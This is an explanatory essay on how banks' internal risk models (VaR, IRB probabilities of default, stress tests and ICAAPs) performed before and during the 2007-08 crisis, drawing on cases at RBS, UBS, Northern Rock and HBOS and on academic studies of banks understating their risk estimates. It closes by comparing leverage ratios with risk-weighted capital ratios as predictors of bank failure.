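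Supervisors checked VaR models by back-testing, or comparing each day's actual profit or loss with the model's figure. Before August 2007, the FSA's specialists saw nothing of particular importance in RBS's results. Those results were weak evidence that the model worked, because they compared forecasts based on calm days with outcomes on other calm days. From August, the daily profit or loss was sometimes eight times VaR. RBS's internal auditors concluded in July 2008 that the historical data had not included market movements like these. The FSA made RBS reapply for approval of the model, but the FSA's panel did not consider the application until March 2009, five months after the bank's rescue.

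The model had also kept RBS's capital requirement low. Unusually, RBS had permission to use VaR for asset-backed securities. The FSA's inquiry concluded that holding too little capital against trading positions had played an important role in the bank's failure.

Better data would have helped, but probably not enough. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared eleven large banks and securities firms, using interviews by supervisors from five countries. When the firms recalculated VaR with data from the crisis, most of the figures rose by between 30% and 80%, and the largest increase was at least 200%. Even if RBS's VaR had been three times as high, its losses on the worst days would still have been more than two and a half times that higher VaR.

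Some securities had no history of bad years to include. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools other securities, often backed by mortgages, and pays investors in order of seniority. If the junior investors in a $100m CDO absorb the first $30m of losses, investors in the most senior part, the super-senior tranche, lose nothing when the pool loses $25m but lose $10m when it loses $40m. Rating agencies gave these tranches their top grade, AAA, and some banks estimated the tranches' risk from the past prices of AAA corporate bonds. But a highly rated company usually gets into trouble for reasons specific to that company, while a general fall in house prices can damage a whole pool of mortgages at once.

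### How rare is a very bad day?

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that his bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane calculated that if daily losses followed a bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would happen only about once in the age of the universe. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model was wrong.

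Large price moves are much more common in financial markets than the bell curve implies, a pattern statisticians call "fat tails". The table compares the bell curve with a common fat-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, using the same standard deviation for both and 250 trading days a year.

| One-day loss greater than | Bell curve: once every | Fat tails: once every |
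|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 44 trading days | 49 trading days |
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 7 months |
| 4 standard deviations | 126 years | 16 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years | 2½ years |
| 7 standard deviations | 3 billion years | 7 years |

A bank that looked only at moderately bad days could not tell a bell curve from a fat-tailed distribution. Even the 99% VaR is similar, at 2.3 standard deviations for the bell curve and 2.6 for the fat-tailed distribution. At a 99.9% confidence level the figures are 3.1 and 5.9, so a bank that wrongly assumed a bell curve would hold about half the capital it needed.

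This problem is separate from the use of calm data, as Haldane's figures for British share prices illustrate. The standard deviation of monthly changes was 4.1% both in the calm decade and over three centuries of records. But kurtosis, a standard measure of how fat a distribution's tails are, was 16 times as high in the long record. A bank could therefore have measured ordinary volatility correctly and still badly underestimated the chance of a crash. Haldane calculated that a firm that used the calm decade to price insurance against share prices falling by more than half would have charged nearly 90% too little.

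Switching to a fat-tailed distribution would not have settled how much capital a bank needed. Extreme losses are rare even when tails are fat, so banks would have had few examples to use in estimating how fat the tails were.

### When every bank sells at once

A bank's VaR model assumes that the bank's own actions do not affect market prices. This is nearly true for one bank on a normal day, but not for many banks that own the same securities and follow similar rules.

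Suppose ten banks each own £5 billion of the same bonds and limit their VaR to £100m. Their models estimate the loss on a very bad day at 2%, so every bank is exactly at its limit. The market then becomes more volatile and the estimate rises to 3%, which raises each bank's VaR to £150m. To get back to the limit, each must sell a third of its bonds. One bank selling alone could probably find buyers for £1.7 billion, but all ten are trying to sell almost £17 billion in total, and each bank's usual buyers are the other nine. Prices fall, the estimates rise again, and the banks have to sell more.

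Shin and another economist, Jon Danielsson, call this endogenous risk, because it comes from how people in the market react to events and to each other. Shin's account of how lenders cut off Northern Rock describes a similar process.

Correcting for data from calm periods could make this problem worse. Many of the firms that the Senior Supervisors Group interviewed planned to make VaR respond faster to jumps in volatility. Each firm would get an earlier warning, but if they all acted on it, they would start selling at the same time.

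Haldane estimated the effect on British banks by recalculating each bank's VaR on the assumption that other banks were in trouble too. VaR typically rose by about 40%, and it almost doubled for some banks. These estimates probably understate the problem, because they rely on past share prices and do not trace how forced sales spread from one bank to the next.

Hedges, which are trades meant to offset losses on other positions, had the same weakness. Many firms hedged their mortgage securities by betting against the same few credit indices. This crowding made the hedges less effective, and some firms lost money on both the securities and the hedges. Others bought protection from specialist bond insurers, which had insured so many mortgage securities that they were least able to pay when the banks most needed the money.

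When planning for a cash shortage, the firms also mostly assumed that only one firm would be in trouble. Many firms expected that they could borrow against collateral whatever happened, as the SEC had assumed in its liquidity test for Bear Stearns.

Haldane acknowledged that no bank could have modelled all of this. To predict the effects of Lehman Brothers' failure, a bank would have needed to know who owed what to whom across the whole financial system, which even the authorities did not know. Even without that information, though, a bank could still have asked what would happen if it had to sell at the same time as its competitors.

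### Scenarios that a bank would survive

Stress tests could have made up for some of these weaknesses, because a bank can choose a scenario that has never happened. But several firms in the supervisors' comparison based their stress tests on the same historical data as their VaR, so they learned nothing new from the tests. Another firm tested only a short shock because it assumed it could sell its assets quickly.

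A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA held seminars with banks about stress testing. Haldane recalled that officials asked the banks why their scenarios were so mild. When one banker replied that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, the others looked at their shoes. The banker reasoned that if something that bad happened, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

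This is one unnamed banker's remark, recalled by an official after the crisis had proved the banker right. The Senior Supervisors Group found a different obstacle at some firms, where risk managers had wanted to run severe scenarios but could not persuade senior managers to take them seriously. The larger the shock, the less plausible it seemed. The FSA noted in April 2008 that the chairman of RBS's Global Markets business had "a very negative view" of stress testing. Northern Rock's board thought the closure of all its markets was implausible, so it left this out of its 20 scenarios.

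Outsiders would struggle to tell disbelief from self-interest, and a manager could easily have been influenced by both without deliberately understating a risk. Either way, the bank's scenarios gave it little reason to change its plans.

Haldane also doubted that banks used the results. When the Bank of England and the FSA later asked them to work through a severe recession, some said it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year for Basel II. He concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage their regulators, which he called "regulatory camouflage". If he was right, the stress tests in many banks' ICAAPs had little to do with how those banks were run.

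### How UBS lost $50 billion of securities from view

In April 2008, UBS, a large Swiss bank, explained its losses to shareholders. According to the trade-press summary *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank blamed lack of attention, overconfidence and poor risk management procedures. It had written down its subprime holdings by $18.7 billion in 2007 and by another $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008.

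The Swiss Federal Banking Commission ordered UBS to investigate itself, then made its own inquiries. Its report *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's main conclusions. UBS had not understood the size or nature of its exposure to American mortgages until August 2007.

The bank's directors did not think they were taking large risks. They repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits, and preferred to hold securities that the bank could sell rather than loans that it would have to keep. But they set ambitious targets for the investment bank, and its staff could grow the business by buying securities that the bank's risk measures treated as almost riskless.

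Super-senior CDO tranches fitted this description. They paid so little interest that outside investors did not want them, so UBS kept those it created and bought others. It could profit from them because its trading units borrowed from the parent company at the same low rate whatever they bought. By the summer of 2007 UBS held about $50 billion of these tranches. They led to write-downs of about $21.7 billion, the largest source of its losses.

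For some of the tranches, UBS bought protection that covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. It then treated those tranches as fully hedged and left them out of its risk reports. If a $1 billion position lost a fifth of its value, the protection would cover at most $40m of the $200m loss. UBS would lose at least $160m on a position its senior managers had not seen in their reports. Staff had considered harsher assumptions for the risk models but rejected them as unrealistic.

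The traders were also sure they could sell the tranches at short notice. But by the end of the boom, investors would not buy them, so the CDO business depended on banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup keeping them. In a crisis, the most likely buyers would have been banks that already owned too many. Even the unit that managed UBS's liquidity had put spare cash into AAA asset-backed securities, expecting to be able to sell them within a month. UBS had to write down this reserve by $1.99 billion.

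A bank has reasons to blame its losses on organisational mistakes, which are less damaging than dishonesty and spread responsibility widely. The regulator interviewed the people involved and found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks for bonuses or that risk controllers had ignored dangers they recognised. But it kept its full report confidential, so outsiders cannot check how strong the evidence was.

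### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission held UBS responsible but wrote that "no one could have foreseen" how the crisis would unfold or how quickly. That claim also excused the regulators, who the commission admitted had not recognised the danger in time.

There had been warnings, some from inside UBS. From early 2007, its research analysts published evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, and they gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". After losses at a hedge fund business within the group, internal auditors told a risk committee that super-senior tranches could lose their protection suddenly. The committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis began. The Bank of England publicly warned about wholesale funding in April 2007.

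In the third quarter of 2006, several of UBS's competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some firms had identified the main risks by the middle of 2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge. By its account, hedging stopped being affordable in the second quarter of 2007. UBS was still adding super-senior tranches that quarter.

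The supervisors found several differences between the firms:

| | Firms that did better | Firms that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers discussed the risk | From mid-2006 at some firms | In 2007, when it was harder to act |
| Value of complex securities | Own analysis of the underlying loans; sometimes a small test sale | Heavy reliance on credit ratings; super-senior tranches kept at or near face value |
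| Measures of risk | Several, sometimes including the total size of positions | One or a few, with assumptions that managers did not challenge |
| Hedging | Planned for the firm as a whole | Left to separate business lines |

The comparison has limits. The supervisors interviewed managers in November 2007, when everyone knew which firms had lost money, and a manager who had sold early for some other reason could easily describe the sale as foresight. Some managers warned against reading too much into hedges that had worked once. The report came out on 6 March 2008, eight days before Bear Stearns needed emergency funding, and covers events only to the end of 2007. It also does not name the eleven firms, so readers cannot see how the better performers fared later.

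The warnings were also incomplete. UBS's analysts expected subprime loans to default, but did not expect AAA securities to lose value. Nearly all the firms in the comparison, including those that did better, had not planned for funding markets to stay closed for as long as they did.

The defence is therefore weak for losses on American mortgages, because competitors with access to much the same information had reduced their exposure a year earlier. It is stronger for the funding freeze, because almost nobody expected it to last so long or spread so widely.

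UBS could have protected itself without a forecast, as Northern Rock could have with its funding. It could have limited the face value of the super-senior tranches it owned, whatever their rating or hedges. Like a leverage limit, this would have been crude, but it would not have depended on the bank's models. UBS's managers had discussed limits on the size of its balance sheet since 2005, but in March 2007 a risk committee rejected a request for firm limits.

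## Did banks shade their estimates in their own favour?

Four studies found that banks tended to report lower risk when they had more to gain from a low figure. Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2007 onwards, so it is much weaker for the boom years before the crisis.

A bank's estimate can be far too low even if the bank did not shade it. If ten banks put a group of borrowers' probability of default (PD) at 1% and 2% of them default, all ten may have relied on data from the same calm years. But if the five banks that were short of capital had estimated 0.8% and the five with plenty had estimated 1.2% for the same borrowers, the shared data could not explain the difference. The four studies therefore look for estimates that are lower where banks had more to gain from a low estimate.

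### Two estimates for one company

Germany's introduction of the IRB approach created a natural experiment. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, over as much as five years. During that period, a large bank had some company loans under the IRB approach and others under the standard approach, and it estimated PDs for both. The estimates affected capital requirements only for the IRB loans, because the standard risk weight for nearly all companies was fixed at 100%.

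Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the German central bank's register of large loans to study 45 such banks from 2008 to 2012. For IRB loans, the banks reported an average PD of 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted within a year. For loans still under the standard approach, the same banks reported an average PD of 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The estimates for IRB loans were too low in every year, including during the recovery after 2009, so the recession alone cannot explain the gap.

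The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so the researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, one using the IRB approach for its loan and the other using the standard approach. A PD describes the borrower, not the loan, so both banks were estimating the same thing. The PD for the IRB loan was 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's PD for the same company in the same year. Correcting the typical estimate by that much would raise the capital requirement from 5.2% of the loan to about 6%.

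The errors were proportionally largest for the loans that banks rated safest. The table divides the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, using reported PD | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
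| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

This fits the incentive, because under the IRB formula a small reduction in PD saves the most capital when the PD is already low. Banks with less capital also reported lower PDs than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year.

Using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. That figure probably overstates the shading, since a probability of default is supposed to be a long-run average and the five years included a severe recession. The comparison between two banks' estimates for the same company avoids this problem.

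Interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported. They charged more on IRB loans than on standard loans, even to the same company, although a lender that believed a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. The use test was supposed to make banks use the same estimates for lending that they gave the supervisor. But this evidence covers only a small part of the sample, and the researchers had to work out the rates from loan balances and company accounts.

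The problem was mainly in new lending. Banks did not simply cut a borrower's PD when its loan moved to the IRB approach, which supervisors would probably have noticed. For IRB loans granted in the year after the reform, banks' PDs underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for IRB loans granted in the year before. There was no such change for standard loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have lowered PDs without altering the approved model by leaving out unfavourable judgements, for example about a company's managers.

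The low estimates may also have an innocent explanation. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%. The first can offer the best terms and wins the loan, so the estimates that end up in the register are too low. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out this effect, but it does not easily explain the higher interest rates. They also say they are not accusing the banks of outright fraud.

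### Lower risk weights after approval

The Basel Committee had intended the IRB approach to reduce capital requirements somewhat, so a fall in reported risk after approval is not suspicious in itself. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, investigated why it fell. They followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which received approval between 2007 and 2010. Approval reduced the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 51.5%. This was enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

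They compared four explanations:

| Explanation for the fall | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks moved into safer loans | The fall disappears after allowing for types of loan | Mixed overall, but the fall remained at banks with little capital |
| The models measured risk better | Reported risk still rises at banks heading for failure | It rose at banks without approval, but not at banks with approval |
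| The models were honestly wrong | Banks end up with more bad loans after approval | Bad loans rose at well-capitalised banks, but not at weak ones |
| Banks manipulated the estimates | The fall is larger at weak banks and smaller under close supervision | Both were true |

Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, those with approval and little capital had reported that their risk was falling. Better measurement does not easily explain this.

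The test for honest error is less convincing. Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledge that weak banks may have had fewer bad loans on paper because they were slower to admit that loans had gone bad. They also argue that closer supervision should not affect honest mistakes, since a supervisor is unlikely to understand a bank's risks better than the bank does. But supervisors sometimes find honest mistakes. The FSA, for instance, rejected the crude scalars some British lenders had used to fill gaps in their data.

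The study's data describe whole banks rather than individual borrowers, so it rules out real differences in risk less thoroughly than the German study does. Its advantage is that it covers many countries with different kinds of supervision.

### Fifteen banks rating the same borrowers

In a syndicated loan, several banks each lend part of the money to one borrower. US supervisors collect the probability of default (PD) that each large bank assigns to these loans. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared each bank's PD with the median for the same loan in the same quarter, using data for 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it.

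Banks can honestly disagree about a borrower's risk. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used the same kind of supervisory data and linked such disagreement to differences in credit models and private information, as well as to incentives. Plosser and Santos therefore tested whether the disagreement followed the banks' need for capital, and found that it did. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower reported a probability of default (PD) about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference in PD between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by about a third.

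Low PD estimates are unlikely to have caused the low capital ratios. Low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so on their own they would have given the banks with the lowest PDs the highest ratios.

Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time to test whether bolder banks simply chose to hold less capital and sincerely thought their borrowers were safer. When a bank's capital ratio was lower than usual for that bank, its estimates of the probability of default also tended to be lower relative to other banks' estimates. A permanent difference in attitude between banks cannot produce that result. The link with capital was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, than for companies with publicly traded shares.

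The researchers then compared the PDs with the interest rates on new loans. At banks with less capital, the PDs explained less of the variation in rates, which suggests that these banks set rates using information missing from their reported estimates. But only eight banks had enough loans for this test.

The study did not check the estimates against later defaults, so it shows that banks short of capital were more optimistic than their peers, but not that their estimates were wrong. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, though they still had a reason to choose models that would produce low requirements later.

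The two studies differ on which borrowers' estimates were most affected. In Germany, Behn and colleagues found the worst underestimates among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital affected PDs more for risky borrowers. Both explained their results by the shape of the IRB formula. Plosser and Santos argued that the formula is flatter at high PDs, so a bank must cut the estimate further to save the same capital. Part of the difference may arise because one study measured errors as ratios and the other in percentage points. But since the formula's shape can explain either pattern, neither pattern gives that explanation much support. Both studies also linked underestimates to scarce capital, which is better evidence that banks shaded their estimates.

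### Trading losses above the reported limit

Researchers can check banks' trading estimates more quickly, by comparing daily losses with value at risk (VaR). Losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR on about 1% of trading days whether a bank takes large risks or small ones, so differences in risk-taking don't distort the comparison.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, counted these excess losses at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A correct model should produce about 0.63 a quarter. When a bank's equity (shareholders' money as a share of assets) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more excess losses in the following quarter. Under some simplifying assumptions, this implies the bank had understated its VaR by about 20%.

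The calculation accounts for lasting differences in the banks' modelling skill and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. It does not fully account for some banks being less prepared for the crisis than others. Poor preparation could both reduce a bank's equity and make its model fail, even if the bank had not shaded its estimates.

To address this, the researchers used the supervisors' system of penalties. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year faces no special scrutiny. From the fifth, it must defend its model, and the multiplier that turns VaR into a capital requirement starts to rise from three towards four. A bank safely below the threshold therefore has a reason to report enough risk to stay there, while one that already expects to cross it has less to lose by reporting too little.

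Banks on course to stay below the threshold averaged 0.28 excess losses in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks on course to land just above it. The gap was almost as large among banks with similar recent records. The researchers argue that model quality should not change suddenly at a regulatory threshold. This is reasonable, but only 24 of the 445 observations fell in the group just above the threshold, and banks with several recent excess losses may have had worse models to begin with.

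The link between low equity and excess losses was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers failed. In that quarter, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more excess losses, compared with about one more in other quarters. Weak banks' figures were therefore least reliable when supervisors most needed accurate ones.

Banks can lower VaR without entering a false number. For example, they choose how much past data to use, and a long period can dilute a recent jump in volatility. Begley and colleagues found that banks' reported VaR responded less to recent volatility when their equity was low. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova later found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods of calculating VaR. Banks can defend each of these choices on technical grounds, so shading is hard to prove in a particular bank.

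### The case for the models

Differences in risk weights between banks are not by themselves evidence of bias. A bank that lends mainly on well-secured mortgages should have a lower average risk weight than one that lends to small companies, and Basel II was designed to produce that difference. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) examined data from more than 100 large banks. It attributed much of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in the banks' assets, and some of the rest to differences in bank and supervisory practices.

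The Committee also collected from 32 international banks their estimates for loans to governments, banks and companies, to compare how they rated similar exposures. According to Mariathasan and Merrouche, an earlier comparison found that modelling choices were an important reason for differences in risk weights for trading.

The Committee's conclusion is compatible with the studies of bias. The Committee examined why average risk weights differed between banks, and the mix of assets explains much of that difference. The German and American studies compared estimates for the same borrower, so the mix of assets could not affect their results. A comparison between banks would also miss shading that all of them did to the same extent.

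Finer risk measurement also had some of the benefits its supporters expected. In Germany, banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and the increase was larger for companies with low PDs. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which uses the same German register, also found that these banks' lending became more sensitive to estimated risk.

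A model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them. If a bank puts two companies' PDs at 0.5% and 1%, and the true figures are 1% and 2%, it will correctly rank the first as safer but hold too little capital against both. The German IRB models were better than the models for loans under the standard approach at separating companies that defaulted from those that did not. But their underestimates were proportionally largest for supposedly safe companies, where lending grew most. The new IRB loans were at least as risky as the standard loans but required less capital. Behn and colleagues did not try to judge whether the additional lending justified holding less capital against this risk.

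Mariathasan and Merrouche, in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights: evidence from 2007-10*, found that risk-weighted capital ratios under Basel II predicted bank failures more reliably than a simple leverage ratio when the risk of a crisis was low, but less reliably when it was high.

### Before 2007 and after

IRB estimates could not reduce a bank's capital requirement until Basel II took effect in 2007, so the three studies of credit risk mostly describe the crisis and the years after it. The German comparison of loans granted in 2006 and 2007 is the closest in time to the boom, and it suggests that estimates for new loans got worse as soon as they began to affect capital requirements. Banks could have prepared favourable models before 2007, but these studies do not test that.

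VaR already determined capital for trading before the crisis, and the early evidence from trading points against shading. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample averaged only 0.09 losses above VaR a quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, so they were overstating their risk on ordinary days. From 2007 to 2009 the average rose to 1.52. Many models failed together in those years, which is consistent with errors caused by calm data and fat tails. Shading helps to explain why the failures were more frequent at banks with little equity. RBS's choice of a 96% confidence level for its first ICAAP did favour the bank before the crisis, but it is a single case, and RBS disclosed the choice to its supervisors.

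The researchers' conclusion depends on similar patterns in different data, since none of them observed a banker deciding to lower an estimate. Each study makes up for a weakness in another. The German study checks estimates against defaults but covers only one country. The American study compares several banks' estimates for the same borrower but doesn't check them against the outcome. In the trading study, outcomes are known within a day, but the sample is only 16 banks. In all four studies, banks with less capital reported less risk than other evidence or other banks' estimates would suggest. This is good evidence that estimates tend to favour the estimator when they determine the estimator's own costs, although the size of the bias varies too much between studies to give a single figure.

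Supervisory approval did not prevent this. German supervisors had approved every model used to set capital requirements in Behn and colleagues' study, and they could delay approval until they were satisfied. But they examined hundreds of models one at a time, which made a small, consistent error hard to detect.

Banks seem to have shaded their estimates less when they were checked more closely. In Mariathasan and Merrouche's comparison, reported risk fell less after approval in countries with stronger external auditing, such as a legal duty for auditors to report a bank's misconduct. It fell more where one supervisor oversaw many banks with approved models. These countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to supervision. The American finding about private companies is consistent with this pattern, since banks had more room to shade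 an estimate when outsiders knew little about the borrower.

German supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, so they could not use them to check the probabilities of default that banks reported. The rates were a better guide to what a bank believed, because it saved capital by reporting too low a probability but lost money by charging too low a rate.

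## How much of the crisis can be blamed on internal assessments?

Before Basel II applied, banks had already taken most of the risks that ruined them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) pointed out that the credit crunch began under the cruder rules of Basel I. American commercial banks were under those rules throughout. Northern Rock had been funding its growth from the markets for nearly a decade when the FSA approved its models.

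HBOS, a large British bank that failed in October 2008, followed the same pattern. The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry by the two regulators that replaced the FSA, describes a simple bank that managed its lending badly and depended on fragile funding. By early 2007, when market analysts still admired HBOS, its strategy had left it badly exposed to a recession or a funding freeze.

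The credit models and ICAAPs came into use too late to bear much of the blame for the crisis, but timing does little to excuse self-measurement in general. The Basel Committee agreed in 1996 to let banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading, and RBS was one of the banks that then held too little capital.

### Would a better assessment have saved RBS?

The FSA's inquiry concluded that RBS would have failed even if the FSA had based the bank's capital guidance on the corrected ICAAP, which added £3.1 billion to the bank's own estimate, because the later losses were so large. The FSA had an interest in finding that its own leniency made no difference, but the figures support its conclusion. In April 2008 RBS announced a £12 billion share sale, almost four times the £3.1 billion correction, and it still failed that October. The sale more than covered the £8.1 billion of its 2008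 losses that directly reduced its regulatory capital, but lenders did not believe that the remaining capital could absorb the losses still to come.

The inquiry also estimated RBS's capital at the end of 2007 under the definitions in Basel III, the international rules that followed the crisis. The middle row below combines the inquiry's figures to separate the effect of the new definition of capital from that of the new risk weights.

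| RBS at the end of 2007 | Capital, £bn | Risk-weighted assets, £bn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68 | 609 | 11.2% |
| Basel III's best-quality capital only | 15.4 | 609 | 2.5% |
| Basel III risk-weighted assets as well | 15.4 | 783 | 2.0% |

Most of the fall comes from the definition of capital that regulators had agreed internationally. About 60% of RBS's published capital belonged to outside shareholders in businesses it controlled, mainly its partners in the ABN AMRO takeover. That money could cover losses in those businesses but not elsewhere in RBS. The bank also relied heavily on preference shares and long-term debt, which did not absorb losses in the crisis.

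RBS's own models were partly to blame for the rest of the fall. The extra £174 billion of risk-weighted assets came mostly from trading and from deals with other financial firms, and RBS had measured part of that risk with its VaR model. At the 8% minimum, the extra assets would have required almost £14 billion of capital, far more than the correction to the ICAAP.

RBS would have needed £18 billion more of the best-quality capital to reach Basel III's 4.5% minimum, or £56 billion more to reach the 9.5% that regulators later set for the largest banks in normal times. Its five main British rivals averaged 5.7% on the same measure. Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, wrote that the new rules would have stopped RBS from paying dividends from 2005 onwards and from bidding for ABN AMRO. These estimates rely on hindsight, since regulators agreed the definitions only in 2010, and they don't account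 for how RBS might have adapted to them.

RBS was even further from the new standard on liquidity. At the end of August 2008 it had between 18% and 32% of the easily sold assets that Basel III would require, a shortfall of at least £125 billion. An extra £3.1 billion of capital would have done very little to reduce that shortfall.

The case for tougher guidance is stronger if the timing of extra capital mattered more than the amount. In September 2007 RBS was weeks away from completing the ABN AMRO takeover, mostly with borrowed money. A higher capital target might have forced it to issue more shares or reconsider the deal. But RBS and its partners had published their offer in July, so the FSA would have had to act earlier than it did.

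At HBOS, better estimates of loan losses could have made more difference. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards said in *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) that losses in three divisions would have made the bank insolvent whatever happened to its funding. Capital absorbs such losses, so a realistic estimate would have shown that HBOS needed to raise more capital or lend less. Someone would still have had to act on the estimate. The FCA and PRA found that the FSA had identified several of the bank's main risks before 2005 but failed to make HBOS reduce them enough.

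### What Basel II made worse

Critics charge that Basel II released capital just before banks needed it. Northern Rock's higher dividend fits that criticism, but the transitional floors delayed most of the relief. The FSA also expected the switch to weaken the capital positions of the major British banks as a group.

RBS nevertheless included part of the expected benefit in its plans before receiving it. According to the FSA, the bank assumed that in early 2008 supervisors would approve changes to its credit models that would cut its risk-weighted assets by £62 billion. At the 8% minimum, that would have lowered its required capital by about £5 billion. In March a planning paper for the board still forecast a capital ratio above 11% at the end of the month, but the provisional figure was 9.01%. The missing approval was only part of the reason, as RBS had also failed to issue £2.3 billion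 of long-term debt that would have counted as capital, had not yet completed the sale of an Italian bank, and had written down some of its assets.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee made a different charge, that the Basel rules had "arguably" made things worse by distracting leading experts. Turner told the MPs that regulators spent 12 years discussing how much capital each type of asset needed relative to the others, and hardly discussed how much banks needed in total. Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, said the models were "pretty worthless" when they really mattered. Both men were criticising rules that their own institutions had helped to negotiate, although they did so after the crisis.

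The best evidence that work on capital distracted supervisors is that the FSA dropped its liquidity reforms in 2004, partly to do that work. But if supervisors had had more time, they might have spent it on consumer protection rather than on liquidity.

Basel II's most damaging fault was that it did not raise the low minimum capital requirement or improve the poor quality of capital. The blame for that belongs to regulators rather than to the banks' risk estimates.

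The committee's verdict that the Basel rules "do not work" in a crisis covers both Basel I and Basel II, and the committee does not always separate them. It says Basel II did nothing to stop British banks' leverage from rising before the crisis, although by its own account Basel II had barely come into force. Basel I allowed most of that increase.

### Which ratio identified the banks that failed?

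Researchers have tested risk weights by asking whether a cruder measure, the leverage ratio, would have identified the weak banks better. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, so a higher figure means a safer bank. Leverage of 25 to 1, for example, is a leverage ratio of 4%. A minimum leverage ratio limits a bank's overall size, however risky or safe its assets are (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021).

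Suppose two banks each have £4 of capital and £100 of assets, with an average risk weight of 20% at the first and 50% at the second. Their risk-weighted ratios are 20% and 8%, but both have a leverage ratio of 4%. The first bank is much safer if the risk weights are right, but if its assets are as risky as the second bank's, the leverage ratio gives the better comparison.

In a 2012 speech, Haldane and his Bank of England colleague Vasileios Madouros compared the two measures across about 100 banks worldwide that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, these 37 banks' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from the others', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

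The result reversed among roughly 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed: the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that simple banks may be easier to model, so their risk weights may be more accurate. They also suggested that the leverage ratio may have been less informative because American banks already had to meet a minimum. A leverage limit gives banks a reason to buy riskier assets, and only the risk-weighted ratio reflects that added risk.

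If the second explanation is right, it weakens the result for large banks too. Most countries did not regulate the leverage ratio before the crisis, so large banks had less reason to manage it. The ratio might have predicted failure less well if regulators had relied on it.

*Bank Capital*, a 2013 study by Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, looked at share prices instead of failures. It followed 381 listed banks in 12 countries from the start of 2006 to early 2009 and controlled for size, funding and other characteristics. Before the crisis, capital had no consistent effect on returns. During the crisis, the standard Basel ratio still had no significant effect, but among the 91 largest banks, shares fell less at those with higher leverage ratios, provided the ratio counted only higher-quality capital.

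Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt suggests in the World Bank's *Bank Capital Regulations* that investors thought large banks could manipulate the risk weights, or that the weights did not reflect true risk. But share prices reflect investors' opinions, and shareholders can lose heavily even when a rescue keeps a bank open. The study is therefore better evidence that investors distrusted the weights than that the weights were wrong. That distrust was dangerous for a bank that constantly had to renew its borrowing, whether or not the weights were wrong.

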